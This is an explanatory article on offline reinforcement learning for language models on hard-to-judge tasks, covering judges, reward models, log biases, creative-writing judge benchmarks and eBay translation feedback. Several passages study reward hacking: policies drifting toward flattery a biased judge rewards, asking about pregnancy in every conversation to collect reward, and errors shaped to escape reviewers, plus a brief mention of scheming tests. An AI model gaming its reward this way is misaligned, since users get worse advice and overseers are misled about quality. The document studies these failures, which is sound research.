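# Offline reinforcement learning for tasks whose output quality is hard to judge

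## What offline reinforcement learning means for a language model

Offline reinforcement learning methods train a decision-making system on a fixed record of past decisions and their results, and the system takes no new actions while it learns. The usual examples are robotics, driving and medical treatment, where trial and error is slow or dangerous. Researchers have also applied the idea to language models, the programs behind chat assistants. The record then contains prompts, answers from a model or a person, and some indication of how each answer turned out. This approach is particularly appealing for fiction, medical conversation and research planning, where no automatic scorer grades answers reliably.

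### Policy, reward and judge

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its choices more than others. The *policy*, the system's rule for choosing, gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. The *reward* is a number that grades the result. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely cited tutorial, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain that the reward function defines what the system should do, and the learning algorithm determines how it does it.

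The RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes how this scheme changes for a language model. The situation is a prompt and the action is a complete answer. An episode is usually one prompt and one answer, and a single reward covers the entire answer. Training starts from a model that already writes well, whereas a classic reinforcement learning system starts from random behaviour.

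Take an invented case. A person asks whether to leave a steady job and open a café, and a model has four possible replies.

| Reply | What it contains | Probability under the logging policy | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | General advantages and risks of self-employment | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B (careful) | A question about savings, and a suggestion to try a market stall first | 0.3 | 0.7 |
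| C (flattering) | Praise for the plan and encouragement to resign | 0.099 | 0.4 |
| D (odd) | A digression on the history of coffee | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The *logging policy* is whatever produced the recorded answers, in this case an earlier version of the model. *True quality* is how good a reply is by the standard people care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. The average quality in the log, weighted by each reply's probability, is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.099 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 0.1, or about 0.55. A policy that always gave reply B would reach 0.7, but no training method has access to the right-hand column.

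Developers therefore put a *judge* in its place, meaning any model that scores or ranks answers. The judge may be a general language model with written grading instructions, or a *reward model*, which developers train on recorded human ratings or comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer. OpenAI used a reward model to train InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose training method many later developers followed. According to the RLHF Book, OpenAI trained that reward model on human comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts, then used it to grade new answers to about 31,000 prompts.

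### The online loop

That second stage is *online reinforcement learning*. The current policy produces answers, the judge scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated policy then produces the next batch.

One common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a simple form in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that only subtracts the average from each score. Suppose the café question draws replies A, A, B and C, and the judge scores them at their true quality. The average is 0.525. Reply B scores 0.175 above it, so the update raises B's probability. Reply A scores 0.025 below it and C 0.125 below, so the update lowers the probability of both. Repeated updates move the policy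 towards B. If the judge gives higher scores to praise, the same calculation moves the policy towards C.

Because the score is a stand-in for quality, developers usually penalize the new policy for moving away from the starting model. They keep a frozen copy of that model, the *reference policy*, and subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the new policy's distance from it. They usually measure this distance with the *KL divergence*, which is calculated by sampling answers from the new policy, dividing each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical.

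The table gives a feel for the numbers, if the logging policy also serves as the reference policy:

- Exchanging the probabilities of A and B gives a divergence of about 0.21, and average true quality rises to 0.61.
- Exchanging the probabilities of A and D gives a divergence of about 3.83, and average true quality falls to 0.31.

The second figure is much larger because D was rare, and D's low quality does not affect it. KL divergence measures the size of a departure from past behaviour, whether or not the departure is an improvement. A coefficient, usually written β, sets the weight of the penalty.

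*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) brought this penalty into offline training for conversation. It argued that nobody knows the true reward function in dialogue, and that a policy which exploits an imperfect substitute can end up worse. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which the judge's score still rises while true quality falls.

### What a log contains

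A *log* is a fixed collection of entries, and a complete entry has four parts:

(*x*, *y*, *p*, *r*)

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *p* the probability that the logging policy gave to that answer, and *r* the feedback or outcome that followed. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, used this format for search engines, advertising and recommendation. One of their examples is a system that shows a reader a list of news articles and records how many the reader opened. For the café question, an entry might hold the request, reply B, the number 0.3 and a thumbs-up.

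Feedback exists only for the answer that the person saw, so nobody can tell from that entry how the same person would have reacted to reply A. Swaminathan and Joachims call such data biased because it over-represents the answers that the old system favoured, and incomplete because it contains no feedback on answers that the system did not give. In a thousand entries for the café question, about 600 would contain reply A and only one would contain reply D. *Coverage* is the extent to which a log contains the kinds of answer that a new policy would give. It would be very poor for a policy that often gave D.

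Many real logs lack the third part, *p*, the probability of the answer. A language model can compute and store this probability for its own answers, but a pharmacist who types a question to a patient doesn't record one. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses only a prompt, an answer and a reward, and treats the logging policy as unknown.

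Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn more reward using only a log of previously scored answers, with no new answers scored during training. Levine and colleagues define it as training on a dataset that is collected once and never altered, with the policy deployed only after training ends. They distinguish this from "off-policy" training, in which the system reuses old experience but keeps collecting more.

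Offline reinforcement learning also differs from plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded answers. A model that imitated the café log perfectly would give reply A 60% of the time and score 0.55, the same as the policy it copied. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim of the offline method as doing better than the average behaviour in the data, by using the rewards to tell good records from mediocre ones.

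### Why the problem differs from robotics

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard case for learning offline, recommending it when exploration is "expensive, dangerous, slow, or ethically impossible". A half-trained self-driving car, for example, cannot safely practise in traffic. Once a robot acts, though, the outcome is often easy to determine. If a gripper drops a cup, a sensor can detect the failure.

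For a language model, judging replies is harder than producing them. A model can write a hundred replies to the café question in minutes without harming anyone, since no one has to read them. Finding out which reply was good might take an experienced adviser an hour, or might mean waiting a year to see how the café does. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as the practical reason for offline datasets, since people could in principle rate every new answer, but it is unrealistic to keep asking them to. Richemond and colleagues add that rating may get harder over time, because two strong answers are more difficult to tell apart than a strong one and a weak one.

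Richemond and colleagues call sampling costly and technically challenging, but it can be done with enough computing power. In most of their experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues assigned 8 processors to inference (running models to produce output) and 32 to training. More computing power does not similarly produce a trustworthy opinion on whether a short story works.

Long conversations are more like the robot's situation. The model's second turn depends on how the person replies to its first, so trying out a new policy requires a real or simulated person. Snell and colleagues note that online methods quickly become impractical when a task needs several steps of human interaction. Simulating the person avoids this difficulty but brings back the problem of trust, because real people might not respond the way the simulated one does.

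A roboticist with a good simulator can often go back to online training. For a language model, however, sampling more answers helps only if a person or a program can grade them. If a reliable judge existed, the remaining reasons to train offline would mostly be that it is simpler and uses less computing power.

### Three arrangements under one name

Papers on language models use the word "offline" for at least three arrangements, and these differ in how much they rely on a judge.

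Both the answers and the feedback on them can come from logs. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early example, derived rewards from implicit signs of satisfaction in people's open-ended conversations with dialogue models. Richemond and colleagues consider a simpler record, a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which they expect to be far more plentiful than paid comparisons of two answers.

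No judge of answers is necessary here if people or events supplied the labels, but sometimes a model supplied them. Richemond and colleagues tested their method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that the RLHF Book lists among those in which a strong language model rated the outputs of other models. Their experiment is therefore evidence about the algorithm, but much weaker evidence about learning from real users. Even a signal from a person may need interpretation. For example, using the sentiment of a person's next message as a reward requires some way to measure that sentiment.

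Developers can also generate the log themselves. They have the starting model answer a set of prompts once, have a judge score the answers, and then train on the resulting fixed dataset. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) does this with a reward model as the judge. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, do much the same with simulated conversations. They call the model that generates the conversations the data logging policy, although no users were involved.

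Lanchantin and colleagues define "offline" only by how many training updates pass between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Training is online if that model is refreshed after every update and offline if it is never refreshed after the start. In their offline runs on ordinary chat requests, a reward model still ranked the answers, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed the training pair.

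This arrangement depends completely on a judge, and how much that matters varies with the task. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling, filtering and fine-tuning as "a form of offline reinforcement learning", and applies it to mathematics dialogues that count as successes only if they reach a valid solution. The café question has no such check. A judge that overrates praise would rank reply C first in the manufactured log, and freezing the log would preserve the mistake.

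**Fresh answers scored against logged events.** The third arrangement takes prompts and later events from the record but samples new answers. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 real conversations between pharmacists and patients, 1,600 of them for training. At each turn, a language model read the rest of the conversation and listed the important facts the pharmacist went on to obtain. The policy proposed a next question, and a grader gave it 1 if it was aimed precisely at one of those facts, 0.5 if it was relevant but imprecise, and 0 if it was irrelevant. The policy also had to decide whether to continue or stop, and it earned credit for a good question only if that decision matched the pharmacist's.

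Wei and colleagues call their method offline because it needs neither live patients nor a simulator. It is not offline by the stricter definition, because the policy generates new questions during training and a grader scores them. Their main algorithm, GRPO, learns from the current policy's own samples, so Lanchantin and colleagues class it as inherently online.

The method still depends on a judge, but for a narrower task. Matching a question to a list of facts is easier than deciding in the abstract whether the question is wise, but a language model both writes the list and does the matching. Wei and colleagues treat the model that writes the list as a "noisy oracle" and tune the instructions for both jobs against small sets of human-checked examples. They also warn about facts that pharmacists routinely ask for, such as whether a patient is pregnant. If the lists include such facts, a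 policy could collect reward by asking about pregnancy in every conversation.

One variant removes the separate judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trains a model to predict what a person will say next. The model writes out some reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the person's actual next words. A parallel version of the experiment uses a language model as judge instead. The probability reflects how predictable a remark was, so it doesn't measure how good an answer would be.

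Another limitation of all scoring against later events is that those events followed the logged reply, not the new reply being scored. Suppose the log shows that the person with the café plan received reply A, resigned, and wrote back four months later that the savings had run out. A grader could reasonably reward a new reply for mentioning savings, which B does and C does not. But nobody observed what the person would have done after reading B.

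## What makes an output hard to judge

A task is hard to judge when the available judges misjudge the quality of its outputs often enough to mislead training. Even if a specialist could judge the outputs easily, the task is still hard to judge when every judge the developer can afford to consult thousands of times is unreliable. A task can stop being hard to judge once someone builds a better judge.

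How much judge error is tolerable depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong. The four café replies form six pairs. Suppose one judge ranks the replies C, B, A, D from best to worst. It orders four of the six pairs correctly, but a policy that maximises its score always gives C, the flattering reply, whose true quality of 0.4 is below the log's average of 0.55. A second judge ranks them B, D, C, A. It orders only three pairs correctly, which is chance level, but still leads the policy to B, the best reply. Most benchmarks for judges report accuracy over pairs, but that accuracy is only a rough guide to what happens when a policy trains against the judge.

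Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for AI safety research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They call a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear evaluation criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though they can't specify exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues reserve "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Hard-to-judge tasks are a wider class, because they include tasks that have a clear standard but no practical way to judge outputs against it.

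### Four causes

Some outputs are hard to judge because people share no standard for them. Two listeners can disagree about whether a joke is funny without either being mistaken. For creative writing, people seem to share a standard in part. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) cites the very similar reading lists of creative writing degrees as a sign that literary tastes converge. In *HoWToBench* (2026), a test of writing ability, expert graders' scores had a correlation of 0.67 with one another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes a creativity test for stories on which raters agree moderately about individual criteria and strongly about the total score.

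In other cases a standard exists, but only costly experts can apply it. An experienced researcher may need an hour to see that a research plan has the wrong control group. For *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) paid experts about $2,260 to annotate 640 long research documents, or roughly $3.50 each. At that price, one verdict for each of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage would cost about $110,000, and training usually samples several answers to every prompt. Developers can limit this cost by asking for only a few expert verdicts during training. Experts can also share the same mistaken belief. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium for carrying light, without supporting evidence.

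The outcome of medical advice often comes late or outside the conversation. A doctor who recommends waiting two weeks before a scan learns whether that was right only after the two weeks, and only if the patient comes back. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI systems, Leike (2024) calls an evaluation "outcome-based" when someone runs the code or the experiment and looks at what happens. He notes that nobody would want to test this way whether an AI agent's actions harm a person.

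Finally, the judge may lack information it needs. It can't assess advice about a drug without knowing what else the patient takes, and in the extreme case it scores a story it never received. A simple test is to supply the missing information and see whether the judge improves. Chen and colleagues asked eight judges whether long pieces of reasoning ended in the correct answer. On average, the judges were right 55% of the time without seeing the correct answer and 82% of the time with it. In *RAVEL* (2026), a high-quality reference text improved a judge of complete pieces of writing more than any other part of its instructions.

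In medicine, however, reference material did not help. When Chen and colleagues' judges compared the insight of clinical reviews, they averaged about 52% without reference material and 50% with it. The judges probably lacked expertise, which a reference document doesn't provide.

### Noise, bias and unfamiliar answers

A judge's score for an answer *y* can be written as

score = *q*(*y*) + *b*(*y*) + *ε*

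where *q* is true quality, *b* is an error that recurs every time the judge scores that answer, and *ε* is random noise that changes from one scoring to the next. Averaging *n* independent scorings divides the variance of the noise by *n* and leaves *b* untouched.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the judge compares reply B (true quality 0.7) with reply C (0.4). If *b* is zero, a judge that scores each reply once ranks C above B about 24% of the time. Averaging nine scorings of each reply reduces this to about 2%. If the judge instead has a consistent bias of 0.4 in favour of praise, C's scores centre on 0.8, and averaging makes the wrong ranking more likely. C then ranks above B 59% of the time with one scoring of each reply, 76% with nine and 99% with a hundred.

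A developer can cancel some biases by other means. Chen and colleagues showed judges the same two pieces of creative writing in both orders. GPT-4o-mini picked the same position both times, and therefore a different piece, on 79% of pairs, compared with 46% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Kimi-K2.6. A developer who knows about this bias can remove it by scoring both orders and averaging the results. The praise in reply C can't be reversed in the same way, because changing it would change the reply being scored.

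Averaging the scores of several judges helps only to the extent that their biases differ. *HoWToBench* found high correlations between the scores given by five language models from four developers, and interprets this as a sign of shared biases. The scores would also correlate if every judge tracked quality well, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the judges share biases. There is still reason to expect it because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, AI systems share training processes and data, and copies of one model share everything.

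The remaining kind of error occurs on unfamiliar answers. Reply D makes up about one in a thousand entries in the café log, so a reward model trained on that log gives D a score that is close to a guess. Scoring D again may still return the same number. Unlike an ordinary bias, this error won't show up when a developer checks the reward model on familiar answers.

In *StoryAlign* (2026), a widely used method of scoring stories picked the better one in 94% of pairs in which models had written both, but in 54% of pairs in which a person had written one of the two. The method may be bad at judging human stories or may simply be biased towards machine prose, and we can't tell which from these two figures. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) raises the related but unconfirmed possibility that, in creative writing, fine-tuned judges revert to the preferences of the models they started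 from as a policy's outputs shift during training.

### Four outputs

A long mathematical proof has an agreed standard, since every step must follow from what came before. If it is written in a formal language, a program can check it, so it isn't hard to judge. A hundred pages of ordinary mathematical prose are hard to judge because few people can follow them and small error rates add up. A checker who assesses each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 13% chance of judging all 200 steps of a proof correctly. A second reader will catch many of the first reader's mistakes, but may well accept the same plausible gap. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the errors that current models already make.

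Readers share only some standards for judging short stories, so one story in a pair may be clearly better, or readers may disagree. Judges can also be biased towards length or polish. Original stories are even harder to judge because they are unlike the ones the judge learned from.

Another example is a reply to a distressed person who writes at night that they can't face going to work again. The reply's quality depends on how they are the next morning or the next month, which the conversation won't show. The judge also knows only what they typed about their history. A trained counsellor would judge the reply better than a general model would, but would still be guessing at its effect. Warmth and agreement are easy to recognise but don't always help, so the most likely error is a consistent bias towards replies that show them.

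Judging an experiment plan takes expertise, and the experiment's result comes late. The result is also imperfect evidence of the plan's quality, since a good plan can find nothing and a bad one can succeed by luck. Unfamiliar mistakes are a particular danger because reviewers may not look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that designs a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden objective) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. A plan is much easier to judge if the experiment takes ten minutes on one computer, because a developer can just run it.

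### How well judges do on stories

Creative writing has the most direct measurements. *Beyond Correctness* (2026, first appeared October 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts in eight genres, including fiction, poetry and promotional writing. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the set only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts were roughly similar in length. Because most annotators agreed on each pair, a judge's failure on these pairs can't be due entirely to the lack of a shared standard.

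Guessing would score 50%. Four standard reward models, which output a number without written reasoning, averaged 52.7%, and fourteen general language models instructed to pick the better text averaged 53.9%. The paper contrasts these averages with 81.8% for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but that figure is the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. The same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%.

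Accuracy also varied widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of English poetry pairs but only 35% of English script pairs. AceMath-7B, a standard reward model, got 62% of Chinese role-playing pairs right and 18% of Chinese poetry pairs. But some categories are very small. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that the category has about eleven pairs. A single verdict would then move the score by about nine points.

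The 52.7% average also calls for some caution. AceMath-7B is a mathematics model, so its weakness on poetry is unsurprising. Its English scores match another model's in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average. This is probably a copying error, which could shift the 52.7% by a point or so. The texts were also only loosely matched for length, since the preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

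OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42% of the Chinese pairs. A judge guessing at random on 600 pairs would rarely score below 46%, so noise alone is very unlikely to explain the result. Either o3 consistently favoured something that the annotators marked down, or the order of the texts affected its choices.

Fein and colleagues took their human preferences from a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt and others vote for the ones they like. Each LitBench pair is two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better. They kept a pair only if both stories had at least 10 votes, the vote counts differed by at least 25%, and the winner was posted later, so that it couldn't have won by being visible for longer. Winners were longer in 65% of the resulting pairs, so they removed pairs until length didn't predict the winner. This left 2,480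 pairs for testing and 43,827 for training. A small reward model trained on pairs without the length correction strongly preferred longer stories.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best untrained judge. It agreed with the votes 73% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for small open models. Both standard and generative reward models reached 78% when Fein and colleagues trained them on the Reddit pairs. Training a generative model to write out its reasoning before judging lowered its accuracy to 72%.

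Votes measure popularity among Reddit users. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that these users are disproportionately male and educated, so they also checked a trained reward model against the preferences of 46 crowd workers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt, and the workers compared the two. The workers preferred the model's best pick 57% of the time and its worst pick 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this check.

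The judge beat the alternative on new stories, which Fein and colleagues take as confirmation that it works on them. But the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, and agreement was still far below the 78% on Reddit. Part of the drop may be because the judge had learned from human stories and was now scoring machine-written ones. Disagreement among the crowd workers may explain another part.

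Newer judges are not much more accurate. Chen and colleagues retested a sample of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench with more recent models, which averaged about 58%. GPT-5.2 scored 53% with plain instructions and 57% with a list of criteria. The best result, 64%, came from Qwen3-32B, which is much smaller than several of the other models. Later models may do better. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six public reward models, which scored 57% to 70% on LitBench and 53% to 59% on a second set of writing comparisons. The paper's own judges were trained on written human critiques as well as preferences, and the better one scored 70% on LitBench and 65% on the second set.

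Li and colleagues also warn that a judge choosing between two answers can pick the right one for bad reasons. On a general set of comparisons, they checked whether the main arguments in the judge's critiques matched the human's when the verdicts agreed. About 26% of the critiques failed this check when training didn't directly reward their quality, and 17% when it did.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model judge's scores for individual qualities of human-written stories with human readers' scores. For surprise, the rank correlation was 0.01.

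It is doubtful whether written reasoning helps judges. The LitBench result suggests that it doesn't. The 81.8% result suggests that it does, but one model's success on one benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule about how to build judges. *RMGAP* (2026) found that generative reward models did worse on writing than on reasoning tasks, while a leading standard model did slightly better on writing, at 67.7% against 65.9%.

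### Is checking easier than producing?

Many plans for supervising capable AI systems assume that it is easier to evaluate an answer than to produce one. Leike describes this as a common theme of such plans and applies it to research: a person who could not do a piece of work may still be able to tell whether it is good, and an AI assistant can help them check. The argument needs four premises:

1. Good and bad outputs differ in some way that people can agree on.
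2. The judge has access to the evidence of that difference when it gives its score.
3. Recognising the difference takes less skill or effort than creating a good output.
4. The judge remains accurate on the outputs that training selects for their high scores.

A joke might take a minute to write, but if listeners disagree about it, no amount of checking will establish whether it is good. A developer can choose an audience and judge the output by what that audience would like, as Fein and colleagues did with Reddit. The judge must then predict the audience's reaction, which can be harder than writing something the audience enjoys.

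The second premise fails when outcomes arrive late. When a judge scores advice about the café, nobody yet knows how the café will do. The premise also fails when the judge lacks information, but that is easier to fix. The figure rose from 55% to 82% when judges received the correct answer.

When judging takes costly expertise, the third premise usually holds for the expert but fails for a substitute judge. A statistician can spot a missing control group in a plan that took a student a month to write, but it doesn't follow that a general language model can. Leike hopes an assistant can close the gap by pointing out flaws. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues trained a model to find bugs that people had deliberately inserted into code, and it missed fewer of them than an ordinary ChatGPT model did. They then asked people to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. People with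 the assistant did better on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, and Leike calls the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'". The argument should be strongest for code, which has a clear standard and all the evidence on the page.

The fourth premise can fail whatever the cause. Bowkis and colleagues argue that after training for human approval, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Leike reports a mild version of this problem in school mathematics. When his team rewarded a model only for correct solutions, people with 45 seconds to check its work became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The team then also rewarded the model for solutions that a small verifier accepted, while a second model produced wrong solutions designed to pass the same verifier. People's accuracy rose as this training continued, although the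 model solved fewer problems than it could have.

Checking takes little work when a trustworthy source can settle individual claims. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion in a set that may be too large to list. Certifying the answer means testing every criterion, but rejecting it takes only one failure. *RLAC* therefore trains a critic to pick the claim most likely to be false, and an outside checker compares that claim with Wikipedia. On eight-sentence biographies, the larger model trained this way reached a factual precision of 0.889 with about 77,000 checks, compared with 0.867 and about 439,000 checks for a method that checked every claim. The reduction in checks depends on having Wikipedia to consult, and no such reference exists for whether a joke is funny or a café will survive.

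In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Leike writes that his team at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning. He remains optimistic about automating research, partly because developers can measure progress in many areas without judging research taste, and partly because a model could try many ideas and keep those that work. Testing ideas this way means judging a plan by its outcome. This suits quick experiments, but for medical or career advice someone has to wait for the outcome and record it.

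## What logged data can tell about quality

Users' reactions to an answer are evidence of its quality, but users often don't intend them as ratings. A user who clicks thumbs-up may only be saying thank you, and one who closes the window may have found what they needed or given up. Before training on a log, a developer has to decide what each kind of reaction shows about quality.

### Five kinds of evidence

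| Evidence | What it measures | What it misses | Who decides to leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating, such as a thumbs-up or stars | The user's opinion when they rate | Errors the user can't detect, and the views of people who don't rate | A user who chooses to rate |
| Behaviour, such as rephrasing or leaving | Whether the user seems to have got what they wanted | The reason for the behaviour | Usually nobody, since it is a by-product of use |
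| Edit to the answer | What the user wanted changed | Faults the user overlooked, and answers too poor to repair | A user who needs the text and thinks it worth fixing |
| Later outcome | What happened after the answer | What would have happened after a different answer | A user who comes back, or an institution that follows cases up |
| A skilled person's action | What an expert chose to do in that situation | Whether the choice was right, and how much worse the alternatives were | The expert or their employer, in the course of the work |

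When a user edits the model's output, the log holds both versions, so they can be compared. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) suggests treating a correction as a negative signal and an answer that someone copies or shares unchanged as a possible positive one. Both interpretations can be wrong, since a person may rewrite a good cover letter to sound more like themselves or paste in a bad one without reading it.

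Outcomes are closer to what people care about, but they also depend on luck. Suppose 60% of cafés survive two years when the owner received reply B, and 50% when the owner received reply A. A developer would need nearly 400 recorded outcomes for each reply to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Experts' actions are available sooner. Wei and colleagues, for instance, rewarded a model for asking about facts that a pharmacist later obtained. But experts mostly act sensibly, so records of their actions contain little evidence about how bad a poor action would be.

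### Coverage, selection and confounding

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence point out that a vocabulary of 30,000 items and a length of 100 allow 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs. A log's coverage of a new policy's answers therefore has to depend on similarity rather than exact wording, and the developer or the model has to determine what counts as similar. About 300 entries in a thousand can serve as evidence about a new wording of reply B, but only one can for a new wording of D.

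*Selection* occurs when the answers that receive feedback differ systematically from those that don't. Reply B asks a question, so a pleased recipient may answer it instead of clicking a button. Suppose A pleases 50% of its recipients and B pleases 70%. Of the pleased recipients, 4% rate reply A but only 1% rate reply B, while 2% of each reply's displeased recipients rate it. Among a thousand recipients of each reply, A gets 20 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, or 67% positive. B gets 7 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, or 54% positive. A therefore looks better than B in the log, and collecting more ratings in the same way only makes this wrong ranking look more certain.

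*Confounding* occurs when a hidden cause affects both the answer and the outcome. Imagine an advice service whose staff write longer answers to harder questions:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) | 19 of 20 succeed (95%) |
| Hard questions | 8 of 20 succeed (40%) | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) |
| All questions | 80 of 100 succeed (80%) | 59 of 100 succeed (59%) |

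Long answers do better than short ones on both easy and hard questions, but worse overall because most of them answered hard questions. A policy trained on the overall results would learn to write short answers, which would leave its users worse off.

If the log records difficulty, a developer can compare answers to tasks of the same difficulty. When people wrote the answers, the log may omit information that influenced them. For example, a doctor may write more because a patient looks ill, but never mention the reason. A language model has access only to its input, so a log that stores the complete input contains everything that could have influenced the model's choice of answer. The developer still has to compare answers to similar inputs.

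Social media engagement is hard to correct for influences other than writing quality. In *RLNVR* (2025), Krishnan and Evans train a model to write posts using likes, replies and reposts from Bluesky, a social network. These counts also depend on the time of posting, the size of the account's audience and the platform's ranking. To correct for this, they subtract the account's average engagement, usually over its last five posts with links. This removes stable differences between accounts but not the effect of timing, so a post published at a lucky moment still gets a higher score than its writing merits.

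### When a system always gives its top answer

Companies usually set their translation systems to show only the most probable output, to avoid giving users inferior ones. If the café model worked this way, all thousand entries would contain reply A. The developer would know how people receive A but not whether they would prefer B. Training can't shift probability towards better-received replies if people have received only one. The usual correction for a log's bias, dividing by the logging policy's probability for each reply, also fails for replies whose probability was zero.

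Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence cite proofs that learning without exploration is impossible in general, but they also describe a partial way around this. Even if a translation system gives only one translation of each sentence, the same words appear in many sentences, so the ratings can show where each word fits. Lawrence and colleagues tried this in simulation in 2017. They multiplied the probability the model assigned to each logged translation by that translation's reward, and trained the model to increase the total.

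This simple objective encourages every translation with a reward above zero, even a poor one. One remedy is to subtract the average reward, so that training discourages translations that score below average. Another is to train a second model to estimate rewards for translations outside the log. The version with estimated rewards did best in the 2017 experiments.

Lawrence and Riezler applied the idea to semantic parsing in 2018, this time with feedback from people. A semantic parser turns a question into a formal database query, and sometimes only one query returns the right answer. They divided each logged output's probability by the total for the logged outputs, so raising a poor output's probability reduced the share left for better ones. The model improved even though its log contained no deliberate exploration. The same approach would probably help less with the café question, because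 a word such as "savings" appears in both good and bad advice, and quality depends on how well the whole reply suits the person.

### Star ratings and searches on eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) was the first study to train neural translation on real users' feedback. It used logs from eBay, which translated English product titles into Spanish. Customers could hover over a title to see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half the titles had five stars.

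Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations again. Their average ratings had essentially no rank correlation with the customers' (−0.05). The experts also barely agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lack of correlation may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of rating strings of keywords as to careless customers. Some customers may also have been rating the product or the purchase. For example, customers gave one star to the title of a bush bean listing that the experts scored 4.66.

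Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues then trained a translation model in several ways and measured BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations:

- The starting model scored 28.4.
- Training with the star ratings as rewards gave 28.2, and shuffling the ratings at random gave the same result.
- Training mainly on the five-star translations gave 34.4, compared with 34.2 for a random selection of the same size and 34.5 for all the translations.

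The log was useful because it contained translated product titles, which the starting model had never seen. The stars added nothing measurable.

The search logs instead recorded which translated title a customer clicked after searching eBay in Spanish. After filtering, 164,065 such records remained. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues rewarded words in the clicked title that matched the customer's query. One customer searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), but the translated title used "cerradura" for lock, so it matched only half the query. This reward reflects what the customer was trying to do, and it shows which word was wrong.

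A model trained with the search reward scored 34.5, about six points above the starting model. But training on the same log without the reward gave 34.4, so exposure to product titles accounts for nearly all of that gain. The reward had a clearer effect on the match with customers' queries, which rose from 63% to 68%, though some improvement is unsurprising because the training directly rewarded that match. The model also had to be trained to imitate logged translations throughout, because otherwise it would have learned to output only query words.

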